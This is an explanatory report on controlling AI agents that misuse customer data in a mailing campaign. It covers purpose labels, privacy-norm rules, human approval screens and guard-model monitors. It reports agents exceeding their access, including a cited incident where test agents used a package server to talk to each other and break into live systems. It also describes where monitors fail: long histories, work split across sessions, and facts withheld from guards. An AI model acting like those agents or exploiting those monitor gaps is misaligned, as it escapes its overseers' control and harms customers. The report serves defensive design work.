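### Purposes attached to the data

Purpose-based access control does this. As *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) explains, the organisation attaches permitted and prohibited purposes to its data, and the software checks or rewrites each query accordingly. The firm could label email addresses for orders, deliveries and visits, and for offers if the customer has consented. It would label the opening hours for visits only. The mailing agent's query might then change like this:

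```
Query from the agent (purpose: offers)
  fields:  customer_id, email, usual_open_hour
  filter:  usual_open_hour is not empty

Query that the database runs
  fields:  customer_id, email
  filter:  offers_consent = yes
```

The agent receives 2,500 contacts without their reading hours, so it cannot write to the 6,000 people who had not consented or time the offers by customers' reading habits. It also reaches the 500 customers who had asked for offers but were previously left out because they had no hour on file. To include them, the software must remove the hours from the query's filter as well as from its results. A query for visit notices would run unchanged.

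The method works only if the stated purpose is true. An agent that could choose the purpose might write "visits" and receive everything. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* derives the purpose from the user's request. Software turns the request into a short-lived certificate that limits the agent to tools whose effects the request justifies. The certificate does not guarantee that the agent will later use the returned data properly. For example, an employee might ask the agent in the morning to arrange visits and in the afternoon to send offers, when the hours it retrieved for the visits could still be in its memory.

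The firm could cover this gap with a rule on the path of the data. SEAgent's rules can match the arguments of calls, so the firm might write:

```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.args.fields.match(".*usual_open_hour.*")
     AND B.args.template.match("renewal-offer.*")
```

This works like the two-state monitor that refuses offers once the agent has read the hours. It allows visit notices but also blocks offers at random times.

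Before each call, the monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) checks whether the purpose, destination and individual data fields are authorised. The paper also uses a separate counterfactual test to distinguish the influence of protected data from ordinary variation in a model's output. A tester applies the same idea by randomising customers' opening hours before launch.

Tracing the influence of data may matter less than stating clearly what the agent may do. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces what could have influenced each tool call and compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorised. In 1,167 paired cases, most of the gain in security came from checking the effects. The study is about poisoned inputs, though. A user's request for more responses may not mention consent, so the firm would have to add that condition to whatever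 the request authorises.

The evidence for withholding access from agents is stronger than the evidence for giving them instructions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites a test in which the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5% when only a prompt restricted the agents. The rate was between 4.0% and 37.0% when the prompt included a list of permitted tools, and zero when software hid the forbidden tools from the agents. Voroshilov's restricted contact search likewise kept the agent from retrieving wider lists.

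Withholding access works only while the agents have no other route to the data. *Subjects, Not Authors* also describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a test environment had no direct internet access but were allowed to use a server that supplied software packages. They used the server to communicate with one another, then exploited unknown flaws and exposed credentials to get into Hugging Face's live systems. The firm's agents could pass on reading hours far more easily, by writing them in a customer's notes.

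### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong with the timing even though nothing leaks. According to the theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits its context, and not on how secret the information is. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information, and the condition under which it may pass, such as consent. For the opening hours, they might look like this:

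| | Visit notices | Renewal offers |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Customer | Customer |
| Information | Hour when the customer reads email | Hour when the customer reads email |
| Sender | Customer database | Customer database |
| Recipient | Visit planning | Sales |
| Condition | Only to prevent missed visits | Only to prevent missed visits |

Sales breaks the condition by using the hour for an offer. The table also shows why software that treats the whole firm as one recipient would miss the problem.

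To enforce such norms, the firm has to write them in a form that software can check. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) recounts that early work expressed norms from legislation in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In a version of that notation, the firm's rule on consent for a customer c could be

always: offer(c) → (¬objected(c) *since* consented(c))

This rule allows the firm to send c an offer only if c has consented and has not objected since, so it also blocks an offer that the agent scheduled before c objected.

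The rule has to refer to what the customer did. A simpler rule about call order might require the agent to look up consent before it schedules an offer, but the agent could comply by running the query and ignoring the answer.

The firm can write its contact limit in a similar way, allowing an offer to c only if it has sent c fewer than four offers in the past 30 days. This would block the fifth weekly mailing but not the first. Neither Schneider and colleagues' labels nor SEAgent's forbidden paths include a per-person message count, so the firm would need to add one.

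*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes enforcing these norms in the network, which would run a fixed check on the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels every time data passes between agents and tools. Existing systems that apply contextual integrity during a run mostly leave the decision to a language model, so they cannot guarantee the result.

A fixed check depends on the norms written into it. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that attempts to put the theory into practice tend to rely on fixed norms taken from legal codes, surveys or the researchers' own judgement, although social norms vary and change. This is less of a problem for the firm's ordinary offers, because the sign-up form contains an explicit promise. But the form doesn't settle every case. If an appliance turned out to be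 a fire hazard, most customers would probably want the warning at the hour when they were most likely to read it, even though the firm had recorded that hour only for visits.

### Who writes and maintains the rules

Schneider and colleagues have a central security team define the labels and set minimum levels, while each tool's developers write its policy, because they know best what data it handles. The developers have an incentive to be permissive, so the central team also audits the policies. When the software blocks a combination, it identifies the policy responsible, and only that policy's owner can relax it. This arrangement suits rules about where data may go. But a scheduler's developers have no reason to read the firm's sign-up form, so they cannot write the rule that the mailing breaks.

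Running ToolGuardian's rules added almost no overhead. The effort went into choosing the vocabulary, writing the rules, defining exceptions for legitimate tasks and checking the resulting decisions. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels for the tools in their tests, and people then corrected the labels.

A firm also needs to decide who can approve exceptions. SEAgent can ask the user about a suspicious path instead of blocking it, and if the user answers "always allow this pattern", it writes a permanent exception that takes priority in future decisions. A sales employee who wants more responses could switch off the firm's protection with one click, so the firm should reserve that option for someone who isn't judged by the response rate.

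Someone who knows why the firm collected each piece of data has to assign the purpose labels. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records the conditions for using data. It also recommends that each processing activity have its own policy on which data and services an agent may access. It considers it essential to involve qualified data protection officers.

A firm with 40 columns of customer data and five purposes has a manageable 200 decisions to make, one for each column and purpose. That is far fewer than reviewing every group of three tools would take. A new tool needs no further decisions unless it brings new data, and a new column needs five. The software can refuse every use of a column until someone has made those five decisions, so a forgotten label blocks a useful task instead of permitting a harmful one.

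The firm can base these labels on an existing agreement. *Subjects, Not Authors* takes its rules from a data-sharing agreement that the parties have already negotiated, so a developer doesn't have to write new ones. The firm's nearest equivalent is its sign-up form, which states what the firm may do with an email address. If the firm later changes the form, it also has to record which version each customer accepted, because customers who signed up earlier haven't agreed to the new terms.

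## Can a person or a second model judge the whole workflow?

Purpose labels stop only the misuses that someone foresaw when writing them. A firm that labels its opening hours may overlook a harmful use of its repair histories. The firm may therefore also want a person or a second language model to judge what the agent is about to do. Both can make mistakes through inattention or poor judgement, or because they never receive the relevant facts.

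### Approving messages, recipients or plans

In the mailing example, the firm could ask a person to approve each message, the list of recipients or the plan for the campaign.

| What the person approves | What the person sees | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | A customer number, the template and the send time | 8,000 |
| The recipient list | 8,000 customers, with their consent if the firm adds that column | 1 |
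| The campaign plan | The aim, the data the agent will use, and how it will choose recipients and times | 1 |

Approving each message separately takes the most work and gives the reviewer the least information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured a median of 16.3 seconds per decision with brief approval prompts. At that rate, 8,000 approvals would take about 36 hours.

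The main problem is that the prompts do not show whether the customer consented, so even someone who read all 8,000 carefully would have no reason to object. If the prompts did show this, even a tired reviewer with a one-in-twenty chance of noticing each refusal would almost certainly notice one within the first hundred improper messages, and could then stop the whole campaign.

A reviewer could immediately find the 6,000 improper recipients in the recipient list if it had a consent column. The list would not show how the agent chose the send times, or that it had left out 500 customers who wanted offers.

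A reviewer can most easily find the misuse of data on when customers open messages in the plan, which might include the step "email each customer at the hour when they usually open our messages". The reviewer still has to know why the firm recorded those hours and notice that consent is missing from the plan. The agent may also depart from the plan during the run, so the software should refuse any scheduling call for a customer who is not on the approved list.

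*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person overseeing an agent not benefit from approving its work. That rules out a sales manager whose bonus depends on responses.

### How carefully people approve

Most of the evidence comes from programmers, whose agents ask for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

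Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when they are.

Some users turn off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

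Letting users write their own permission rules does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of 140 such rules left the decision until runtime. Agents carried out 148 out-of-scope actions under these rules, 133 of which users had approved at runtime.

People appear to engage more with plans than with permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they catch more harm. But it suggests that a person would pay more attention to one decision about a campaign than to the last of 8,000 decisions about messages.

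### Showing the reviewer the combined effect

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions that an agent proposed. Half of the actions violated the user's instructions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, so only the file's history reveals the violation.

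Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen contained | Violations approved | Proper actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

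Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Volunteers approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps with each of the last two screens. Violations were far more common than in ordinary work, where reviewers might be less alert.

For the mailing, a screen organised around the effect might contain:

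```
Task:         more responses to the renewal offer
Recipients:   8,000 (2,000 agreed to offers, 6,000 did not)
Send times:   match the customer's usual opening hour in all 8,000 cases
Hours held:   to prevent missed engineers' visits
```

The software would have to compile these lines from the firm's records, because the agent might leave something out of its own account. A reviewer could hardly miss the problem on this screen. But someone first has to decide that the screen should show consent and where the hours came from, which takes some of the same foresight as writing a rule.

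### A guard model that reads the history

A guard model is a language model that judges another model's output or actions. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one, TS-Guard, to check each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard receives the user's request, the earlier calls and their results, the proposed call and, where available, descriptions of the tools. It writes a short analysis and then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. If it flags a problem, the software passes its analysis to the agent, which can try something else.

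TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the 352 unsafe calls taken from the AgentDojo tasks. Its accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged 64 of the 868 safe calls, or 7.4%. GPT-4o, used as a guard without TS-Guard's training, caught every unsafe call but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

TS-Guard also supervised an agent running on GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 56.2% to 1.2%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed rose from 26.9% to 42.8% because the feedback helped the agent return to its task. These tests involve malicious requests or planted instructions. The mailing involves neither, so TS-Guard would face the different problem of recognising when an honest agent misuses data.

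Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeToolBench*, tested whether models can recognise a risky task from the request and the planned calls, before anything runs. Their 1,200 instructions cover 16 areas of daily life, including banking and healthcare. The method they propose scores the instruction on four dimensions, such as urgency and the sensitivity of the data, and each planned call on five more. It flags the plan if

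S = U + max(T + C)

exceeds a threshold. U is the instruction's score, T is the risk of a tool in general, and C is the risk of using it with these arguments for this instruction. With GPT-4o, the method flagged 83.0% of instructions that involved several apps and 80.7% of those that involved one. Simply asking GPT-4o whether the instruction was risky gave 71.5% and 70.3%.

All 1,200 instructions were risky, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure how many lawful campaigns the method would block. The formula also counts only the riskiest call in a plan, so 8,000 mildly risky messages score no higher than a single one if the instruction's score is the same.

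### Judging one step or a whole run

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, compared guards on single steps and on completed runs. Their own guard, StepGuard, can judge both. The figures are average accuracy:

| Guard | Single steps | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 60.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 83.0% |
| StepGuard | 84.8% | 83.0% |

The two columns come from different test sets, so a lower number in one does not prove that the task is harder. But the guards rank differently in each column, and a firm that chose TS-Guard over ShieldAgent-THU for its single-step results would get the weaker of the two on whole runs. TS-Guard may also have an advantage on the step tests, because its own developers created them.

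Even a complete record of one run may not be enough to judge a workflow. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may tell people when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the agent offers slot 10. In another, only the reason for the busy slot changes, to a confidential interview, and the agent offers slot 11. Each offer is proper by itself, but the agent's choice between them depends on the reason it must keep secret.

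Nine models judged the individual actions in 30 trials each. Eight never blocked an action, and the ninth did so in three trials, which was not clearly more often than models blocked harmless actions. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. The models could detect the violation but lacked the information to do so when they judged each action separately.

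Schneider's limit on monitors also applies here. Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard restricted to one run cannot catch such violations without some false alarms. That risk is very small for the mailing, because a guard that has the opening hours can compare them with 8,000 send times in a single run.

### Facts the guard does not have

A guard that read the history of the mailing would find a request for more responses, 16 queries without a consent field, and thousands of scheduling calls. A capable model might notice that the agent never checked consent and ask about it, but however well it reasoned, it could not work out from this history whether the recipients had consented.

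It also could not determine whether the missing consent mattered, because that depends on the wording of the sign-up form. Without the form, a guard will either block some lawful campaigns or allow some unlawful ones. Once it has the form and the consent records, a more capable model should make fewer mistakes in applying them.

Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, measured how much such gaps matter, although they tested acting agents rather than guards. In one task, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it is restricted to managers and the personnel department, but nothing the agent can read shows this. Five models broke the organisation's policy in 286 of 300 risky cases, though their instructions not to ask unnecessary questions may have raised that number. When the researchers gave them the general rules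 but not facts about particular files and people, violations fell to 122. A separate checker with access to those facts judged 93% of runs correctly but missed 37 violations.

Missing information can also make a guard too strict. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, built a guard that checks an airline agent's bookings and cancellations against company policy. When they removed the customer conversation from its input, it approved no changes in 104 runs of tasks that required a change, because the input no longer showed whether the customer had confirmed. The full guard receives the conversation, the policy and a checklist. It raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed correctly in all four attempts from 46% to 58%.

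Developers sometimes withhold information from a guard on purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the guard sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the calls' results or the agent's explanations. Results can contain planted instructions, and an explanation might lead the guard to allow a call it should block. In the mailing, this guard would see that the agent had asked for `usual_open_hour`, but could not compare the returned hours with the send times.

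The same guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A more capable model could reduce these errors, because the guard's input already included the user's words.

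A guard with a low average rate of false alarms can still block most of a lawful campaign. At a rate of 0.4%, it would block about ten of 2,500 offers to consenting customers if it judged each one independently. But the calls are nearly identical, so the guard is more likely to either allow or block almost all of them.

### Long histories and divided work

By the end of the mailing, the guard would have to read a history of more than 8,000 calls. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models and found that as the text grew longer, they detected less unsafe content but recognized safe content about as well as before. Splitting the text into chunks helped, but it would help less with the mailing, because a chunk full of scheduling calls would not include the query that fetched the hours.

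More capable models may cope better with long sessions, but a firm has to test this. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) gave seven monitor models two runs to compare and the rule to apply. Two of the models were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. When monitors saw only one run, which contained no evidence either way, accuracy stayed at about 50% whether the session had 2 turns or 64.

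Splitting the work across sessions can remove the evidence from the guard's history entirely. Suppose the employee asks the agent on Friday to save a file of customers with a "best contact time" for each. On Monday, in a new session, the employee asks it to send the offer at the times in the file. That instruction looks ordinary to a guard that reads only Monday's history, and even a better model could not reconstruct what happened on Friday from that history.

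The firm could solve this with taint tracking that carries over from one session to the next. Hossain and colleagues' approval screen relies on a monitor that tracks files this way within a task. The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 without the links between files and their sources. It caught 51 when part of the activity went unrecorded. With those gaps in the record, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

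A similar problem arises when one agent gives a task to another. The second agent's guard receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so the task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the second agent's actions before its results return to the first agent.

A simple count can work better than judgement when the harm accumulates. In another test, Pandey and colleagues ran an agent on Qwen3-30B 60 times. In 22 runs, it disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to, although each disclosure was permitted. A guard that compared each action with the stated purpose still left 20 such runs, while one that added up the disclosures left none and blocked no harmless runs. Enforcing the firm's monthly contact limit likewise requires an accurate count more than a cleverer guard.

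### Judging before the messages go out

A guard that waits for a complete run has the most evidence, but may be too late to prevent harm. In the mailing, the agent schedules the messages in advance, so the firm can hold the whole schedule until a person or a model has reviewed it. The only downside is a delay. If the agent sent each message immediately, some customers would receive theirs before any pattern appeared.

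Testing whether a guard acts in time requires a definite moment when the harm begins. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the earliest action in each run that would cause a concrete hazard, and excludes runs without a clear one from its timing results. The first offer to someone who had refused offers would be easy to mark, but the start of the misuse of opening hours would be harder because one offer at 21:00 could be a coincidence.

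Some facts emerge only after the review. The message tool still has to check for late objections, and no reviewer can be sure how customers will react to the timing. The firm could limit the number of people affected by sending the first 100 messages and waiting for complaints before releasing the rest. But if one customer in a hundred would complain, there is still about a 37% chance that none of the first 100 will.
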